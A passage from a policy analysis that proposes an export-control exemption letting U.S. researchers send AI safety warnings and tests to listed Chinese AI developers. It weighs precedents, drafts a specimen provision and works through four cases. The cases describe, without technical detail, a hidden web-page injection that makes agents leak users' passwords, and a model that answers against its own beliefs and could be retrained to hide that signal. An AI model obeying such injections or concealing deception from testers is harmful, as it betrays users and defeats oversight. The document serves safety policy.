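For now, keeping chip sales separate from safety commitments seems wiser. China would keep any chips it received, but a company could quietly drop a promised safety test a month later, and the United States has no good way to check. Bessent said in November that the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, but that Chinese orders were scarce (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). So to get a serious commitment, Washington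 would probably have to offer better chips, which it is least willing to sell. Reliable verification hardware would make a bargain more reasonable, because each side could check that the other was keeping its promise.

Sharing an incident report or a better way to run tests doesn't require a bargain. If it makes Zhipu's next model less likely to attack a hospital, Americans benefit even if China gives nothing in return.

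## Writing an exemption for AI safety work

Incident reports and test methods may be worth sharing with Zhipu, but American law can require a license for the private files that go with them. An official who wanted to create an exemption would have to decide its form, what and whom it covers, and its conditions. OpenAI and a group of lawyers have each proposed exemptions for AI safety testing, but neither proposal deals with companies on the Entity List.

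### Existing proposals

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House about rules that slow down safety testing. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked BIS and the State Department's arms-export office either to issue "general authorizations" for AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive subjects, or to confirm that companies don't need permission for it. The aim was to let companies work with "vetted personnel" without a long licensing process.

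Lehane didn't define safety work or say who would vet the staff. The same letter was more precise about child-safety testing, for which OpenAI asked for immunity from prosecution only when tests were run under strict containment, using methods that a Justice Department unit or a similar body had cleared.

Five weeks later, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) made a more detailed proposal in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and showing one of them a sensitive test result can be a deemed export, even in San Francisco. A license can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. A company may therefore have to delay its model, leave foreigners out of the tests or risk breaking the law.

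Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to publish guidance first, then create a license exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the arms rules. They suggest limiting both to foreigners from low-risk countries and to organizations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. Under the EAR, Americans already need no license to share some biological technology with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The arms rules are stricter, because even their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out biological agents.

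Both proposals would mainly help an American developer work with foreign experts on its own tests. No published proposal appears to exempt safety work with a listed developer, so the design below is analysis based on precedents.

Bloomfield and colleagues also give a reason to keep any exemption narrow. A developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users. That is a good reason to test the model before releasing it, so an exemption should cover the test without excusing the release of a dangerous model.

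### The Huawei precedent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already let Americans send private security warnings to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In its temporary general license for Huawei, BIS (2019) kept the company on the list and changed only the license requirement.

One clause of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) covered "cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure". The August 2019 text let Americans tell Huawei about security flaws in "items owned, possessed, or controlled by Huawei". The disclosure had to be part of research critical to keeping existing networks reliable, and those networks had to belong to another company already serving customers, such as a phone operator.

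Before sending anything, the exporter had to get a signed statement from Huawei listing the items and the clause that allowed the transfer. Huawei also had to promise to keep records and show them to American officials. One statement could cover repeated transfers of the same items if the exporter kept a log.

The August revision also removed the license's clause on 5G standards, three months after BIS created it. BIS said other provisions were sufficient, but companies that had planned around the clause had to redo their legal analysis.

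A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the license expire but kept the disclosure clause permanently, as a footnote to Huawei's entries on the Entity List. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) describes 25 public comments. Companies and trade associations sent 13, all supporting the license. The other 12, from individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei or the license. BIS found the comments on cybersecurity "particularly persuasive" and concluded that allowing security warnings would help American national security. The footnote itself doesn't require a signed statement from Huawei.

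BIS dropped two other clauses, which had allowed software fixes for existing networks and consumer devices as long as the fixes did "not enhance the functional capacities of the original software or equipment". That limit makes sense for a phone but is hard to apply to an AI model, because retraining a model to fix one fault can change how it performs on many other tasks.

BIS doesn't appear to have published how many warnings Americans sent under the clause, so its effect is unclear. The clause is still the best precedent for an AI exemption, because BIS accepted that fixing a listed company's products could protect other people. But the footnote covers only Huawei and its affiliates, so the nonprofit can't use it for Zhipu.

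### Lessons from hacking tools and nuclear weapons

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls, added controls on "intrusion software" in 2013. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the Commerce Department's proposed U.S. version would have covered many proofs of concept, the small programs researchers write to show that a flaw is real. Many researchers objected, and the department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, the Commerce Secretary promised to try to remove the controls from the international list.

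The United States didn't get the controls on technology for intrusion software removed, but it did get them changed. Learn Export Compliance dates the main change to December 7, 2017, when the group clarified the controls. The resulting exemptions cover vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, in which people exchange information with those responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. Researchers don't need an approved employer, and officials don't have to decide what counts as good research. But someone could misuse the exemptions by calling the sale of a working attack a disclosure.

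The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later imposed its own controls on hacking tools, along with a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). ACE allows exports of these tools to most destinations (BIS, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). It excludes certain embargoed countries and, with some exceptions, government users in several other groups of countries (Arnold & Porter, 2022). For nearly 40 countries, including China, Law360 (2022) describes "a complex series of limitations and conditions" that also affects private users.

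Exporters therefore had to work out which foreign organizations counted as part of a government. The Bureau of Industry and Security postponed the rule's start, then added examples of more and less sensitive government users to the final version, *Information Security Controls* (2022). A publicly funded Chinese AI institute would be hard to classify under such a test. A rule for AI can avoid this problem by covering organizations on the Entity List regardless of who funds them.

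The American decision to give the Soviet Union basic designs for nuclear safety devices is a weaker precedent, because the government chose what to reveal and didn't give private engineers a standing right to advise their Soviet counterparts. But the decision suggests a sensible limit, which is to explain enough for a rival to build its own version while keeping the details of American systems secret. The nonprofit could explain how to test an agent for hijacking without describing the defenses that an American company uses.

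### Choosing the form

| Form | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the EAR | Works for every recipient | BIS loses control of the file, even if Zhipu gives it to the Chinese military |
| License exception | BIS can set detailed conditions | It usually doesn't lift the Entity List requirement |
| Temporary general license | It can cover listed companies and then expire | BIS can change it halfway through a project |
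| Change to the Entity List requirement | Other export rules still apply | It can be difficult to get the departments to agree |
| List of named partners | Officials know who is taking part | Well-connected organizations have an advantage |

An exclusion would be simplest for researchers, but once a file is outside the EAR, BIS can't require a license when someone forwards it. That may be acceptable for standards work but is harder to defend for a private script that demonstrates an attack.

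An exemption for named partners would be quick to set up, as the Anthropic trusted-partner list was. But the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticizes the Commerce Department and Anthropic for negotiating their arrangement "outside of public view". A small university laboratory might never learn how to join such a list.

The best choice is probably to change the Entity List requirement itself, as BIS did for warnings to Huawei. A footnote to Zhipu's entry would need a unanimous vote of the committee that manages the list, so one department could block it. The footnote would also leave out the Beijing Academy. BIS could instead add a general rule to § 744.11, where it extended the permission for standards work in 2022. That rule could cover every AI developer listed under that section.

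### Items, recipients and purposes

Like most of the standards exclusion, the exemption could cover only EAR99 items and items that BIS controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons. This limit isn't enough, because closed model weights may now be EAR99. The text should also exclude weights, chips and computing time by name.

Whether the exemption should cover training methods is a harder choice. Covering them would let the nonprofit send Zhipu a way to make its model more honest, but it would also allow methods for making agents carry out orders more reliably. Excluding them would block some useful fixes but make the exemption much easier to defend. BIS made a similar choice with Huawei when it kept the permission for warnings and dropped the one for fixes.

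The provision should cover recipients that are listed organizations developing AI models, since they are the ones that can fix those models. It can't override Treasury sanctions on SDNs, and it shouldn't lift the separate ban on supporting military intelligence. If BIS wants to exclude a particular developer, it should do so publicly so that researchers know before they contact that developer.

The exemption should state its purpose as a task, such as reproducing a fault, instead of using the phrase "AI safety". A compliance reviewer can then compare the files with the task, which is much easier than checking whether the sender sincerely wanted to make AI safer.

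### Which conditions are worth the trouble?

Requiring the nonprofit to publish its files would be a poor condition for the exemption. The existing exclusions already help with files it is willing to publish, and publishing dangerous files would do harm. BIS could ask for a short public summary later so that outsiders could see how people use the exemption.

**Notice to the government** lets officials spot a pattern of misuse. Advance notice also lets them stop a transfer, but an urgent warning can't wait a month. It makes sense to ask for notice before a planned test, but soon after an urgent warning is sent.

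Zhipu may hesitate to accept material that the nonprofit has also given to BIS. It would probably object even more to promising, as Huawei had to, that it would show its records to American officials, and Chinese law might not allow it to comply. A simple promise about how Zhipu will use the files is easier to get, although an American court might not be able to enforce it.

Records help investigators and protect honest researchers if someone questions a transfer later. An expiry date gives BIS a reason to check whether the exemption is working. The text should say that transfers made under the exemption remain lawful after it expires, to limit the disruption.

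### A specimen provision

The following text is an illustration. It isn't law, and no agency has proposed it.

> **Warnings and tests for dangerous AI faults**
>
> (a) Section 744.11 does not require a license to send a listed AI developer software or technology that it needs to reproduce, understand or test for a dangerous fault in its own model.
>
> (b) A "dangerous fault" is one that could lead to death, serious injury or major damage to computer systems, or could hide such a fault from testers.
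>
> (c) The item must be EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. This provision does not cover model weights, chips, computing time or training methods. A sender may give each developer no more than 100 test tasks a year.
>
> (d) The developer must first promise in writing to use the material only for a purpose in paragraph (a), and to share it only with people who need it to protect users.
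>
> (e) The sender must give BIS a copy within two working days after sending a warning, or 30 days before sending a test. BIS may stop a test by written notice.
>
> (f) The sender must keep records for five years and publish a summary without dangerous details within one year.
>
> (g) This provision does not permit anything that section 744.6 or Treasury sanctions prohibit.
>
> (h) This provision expires after two years. Transfers made under it before then remain lawful.

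The limit of 100 tasks is arbitrary, but a number is easier to follow than a phrase such as "a reasonable amount". For other safety work with listed developers, BIS could review license applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

### Four cases

**An urgent warning.** Suppose the nonprofit discovers that a sentence hidden on a web page makes agents running on GLM-5.3 send their users' passwords to a stranger. The nonprofit has a description of the problem, 20 sample pages and a private script that creates more.

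The nonprofit can probably send the description today without a license. It would need a license for the script, and BIS could take months to refuse the application. Under the specimen exemption, the nonprofit could send the script as soon as Zhipu signed the promise, then give BIS a copy. Zhipu could also warn the companies that host GLM-5.3.

If the script counted as a hacking tool that the control list restricts for national security reasons, paragraph (c) would exclude it. The nonprofit would then have to describe the attack well enough for Zhipu's engineers to reproduce it.

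**A private test for biological misuse.** The nonprofit has 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus, with expert answers. The set is too large for the specimen exemption, but the answers are a bigger problem because, as Bloomfield and colleagues explain, the EAR control private information about producing pathogens such as Nipah virus and toxins such as ricin. If the answers contain such information, the exemption doesn't cover even one question.

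That is the right result, because the answers could help someone make a weapon. The nonprofit can run the test on Zhipu's open model and publish the scores. It shouldn't send Zhipu the full transcripts without checking them first, because a model can produce controlled information that wasn't in the questions. Just Security argues that the definition of technology covers such information whether a person or an AI wrote it.

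The specimen wouldn't help the nonprofit show the questions to its Chinese colleague in California either. The proposals from OpenAI and from Bloomfield and colleagues address that problem better, but limiting them to low-risk countries would probably still exclude the colleague. A license for one screened employee seems more realistic.

BIS should also confirm that testing a model doesn't count as support for biological weapons under section 744.6. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing doesn't, but they point out that BIS has no explicit guidance on this.

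The nonprofit and Zhipu want to run a joint interpretability project to find the internal pattern that appears when a model gives an answer it doesn't believe. If the partners intend to publish their findings and are free to do so, the research exclusion already covers the project.

A private tool is the difficult case. A program that checks one of Zhipu's models for this pattern would seem to qualify under paragraph (a)(2) if the pattern could hide a dangerous fault. A larger toolkit that also changes the model's internal workings would include more than Zhipu needs for the test and could help someone switch off the model's refusals. The nonprofit should separate the two programs, or apply for a license if it can't.

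Even under the smaller program, Zhipu could train its model until the warning pattern disappeared, without making the model more honest. The exemption can't prevent that, so the nonprofit should ask to test the retrained model with a method Zhipu hasn't seen.

The specimen doesn't cover the loan of computing time on 64 H200 chips to Zhipu. The loan apparently needs no exemption if the chips stay in California. An exemption for chips abroad would be hard to police because safety experiments look much like ordinary training.

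### Testing the objections

**"Safety" has no firm legal definition.** Chinese officials might call a model's answer about Taiwan unsafe, while an American tester might object if the model refused to answer. The specimen mostly avoids this dispute by listing physical harm and damage to computer systems, but it leaves out harms such as discrimination, which some researchers would want to include.

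The words "could lead to" still leave some uncertainty, because almost any mistake in a medical chatbot could conceivably lead to a death. BIS could narrow their meaning with worked examples, as it has done for fundamental research. The objection is therefore a good argument against a broad exemption for "AI safety" but a much weaker one against permission to report defined faults.

**People can relabel capability work as safety work.** Zhipu could train its models on a set of test tasks. The limit of 100 tasks reduces the benefit, but ten organizations could together send it 1,000. Copies of the tasks would let BIS notice this and stop later tests, but BIS couldn't recover the files or see how Zhipu had used them.

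This objection still applies to tests, but it is weaker for warnings, because a description of one fault contains little that could make a model generally more powerful. A cautious official could drop paragraph (a)(2), allow warnings for a two-year trial, and add tests later if the first reports look good.

**Listed military suppliers would benefit.** If a Zhipu agent stops following instructions hidden on web pages, it becomes more reliable for an army as well as a hospital. The exemption can bar the nonprofit from knowingly helping a military-intelligence unit, but it can't keep a general improvement out of the company's other products.

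American intelligence agencies might not want Zhipu to be warned about some flaws, and Chinese authorities might learn of a flaw through Zhipu and use it against people who hadn't fixed their copies. Notifying BIS first would let officials weigh these dangers, but the delay could give criminals more time to exploit the flaw.

This is the strongest objection, and careful wording can't remove it. Officials have to decide whether the benefit to civilians is worth some benefit to the Chinese state. It probably is for an attack that steals ordinary users' passwords. BIS accepted a similar tradeoff when it allowed warnings to Huawei, a company it also considered a threat to national security. The benefit to civilians would not be enough for a flaw found only in a model built for military use.

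**Researchers may avoid the exemption.** The nonprofit would have to classify each file, get a signature from Zhipu and notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and could face heavy penalties for a mistake. A university lawyer may tell researchers not to bother. The earlier rules support this worry. BIS received so many questions about the Huawei license that it revised the text after three months. It also had to publish *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) to answer questions about its hacking rules, such as whether technology for intrusion software becomes EAR99 when someone exports it to disclose a flaw.

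BIS could publish a one-page form and promise to answer urgent questions within two working days. It could also say that it won't seek penalties for honest mistakes that the sender reports promptly. Some organizations would still avoid contact with Zhipu, especially if they thought it could harm their reputation or funding. Sending a warning through CAISI would be safer for them, provided CAISI agreed to pass it on and tell them when it had.
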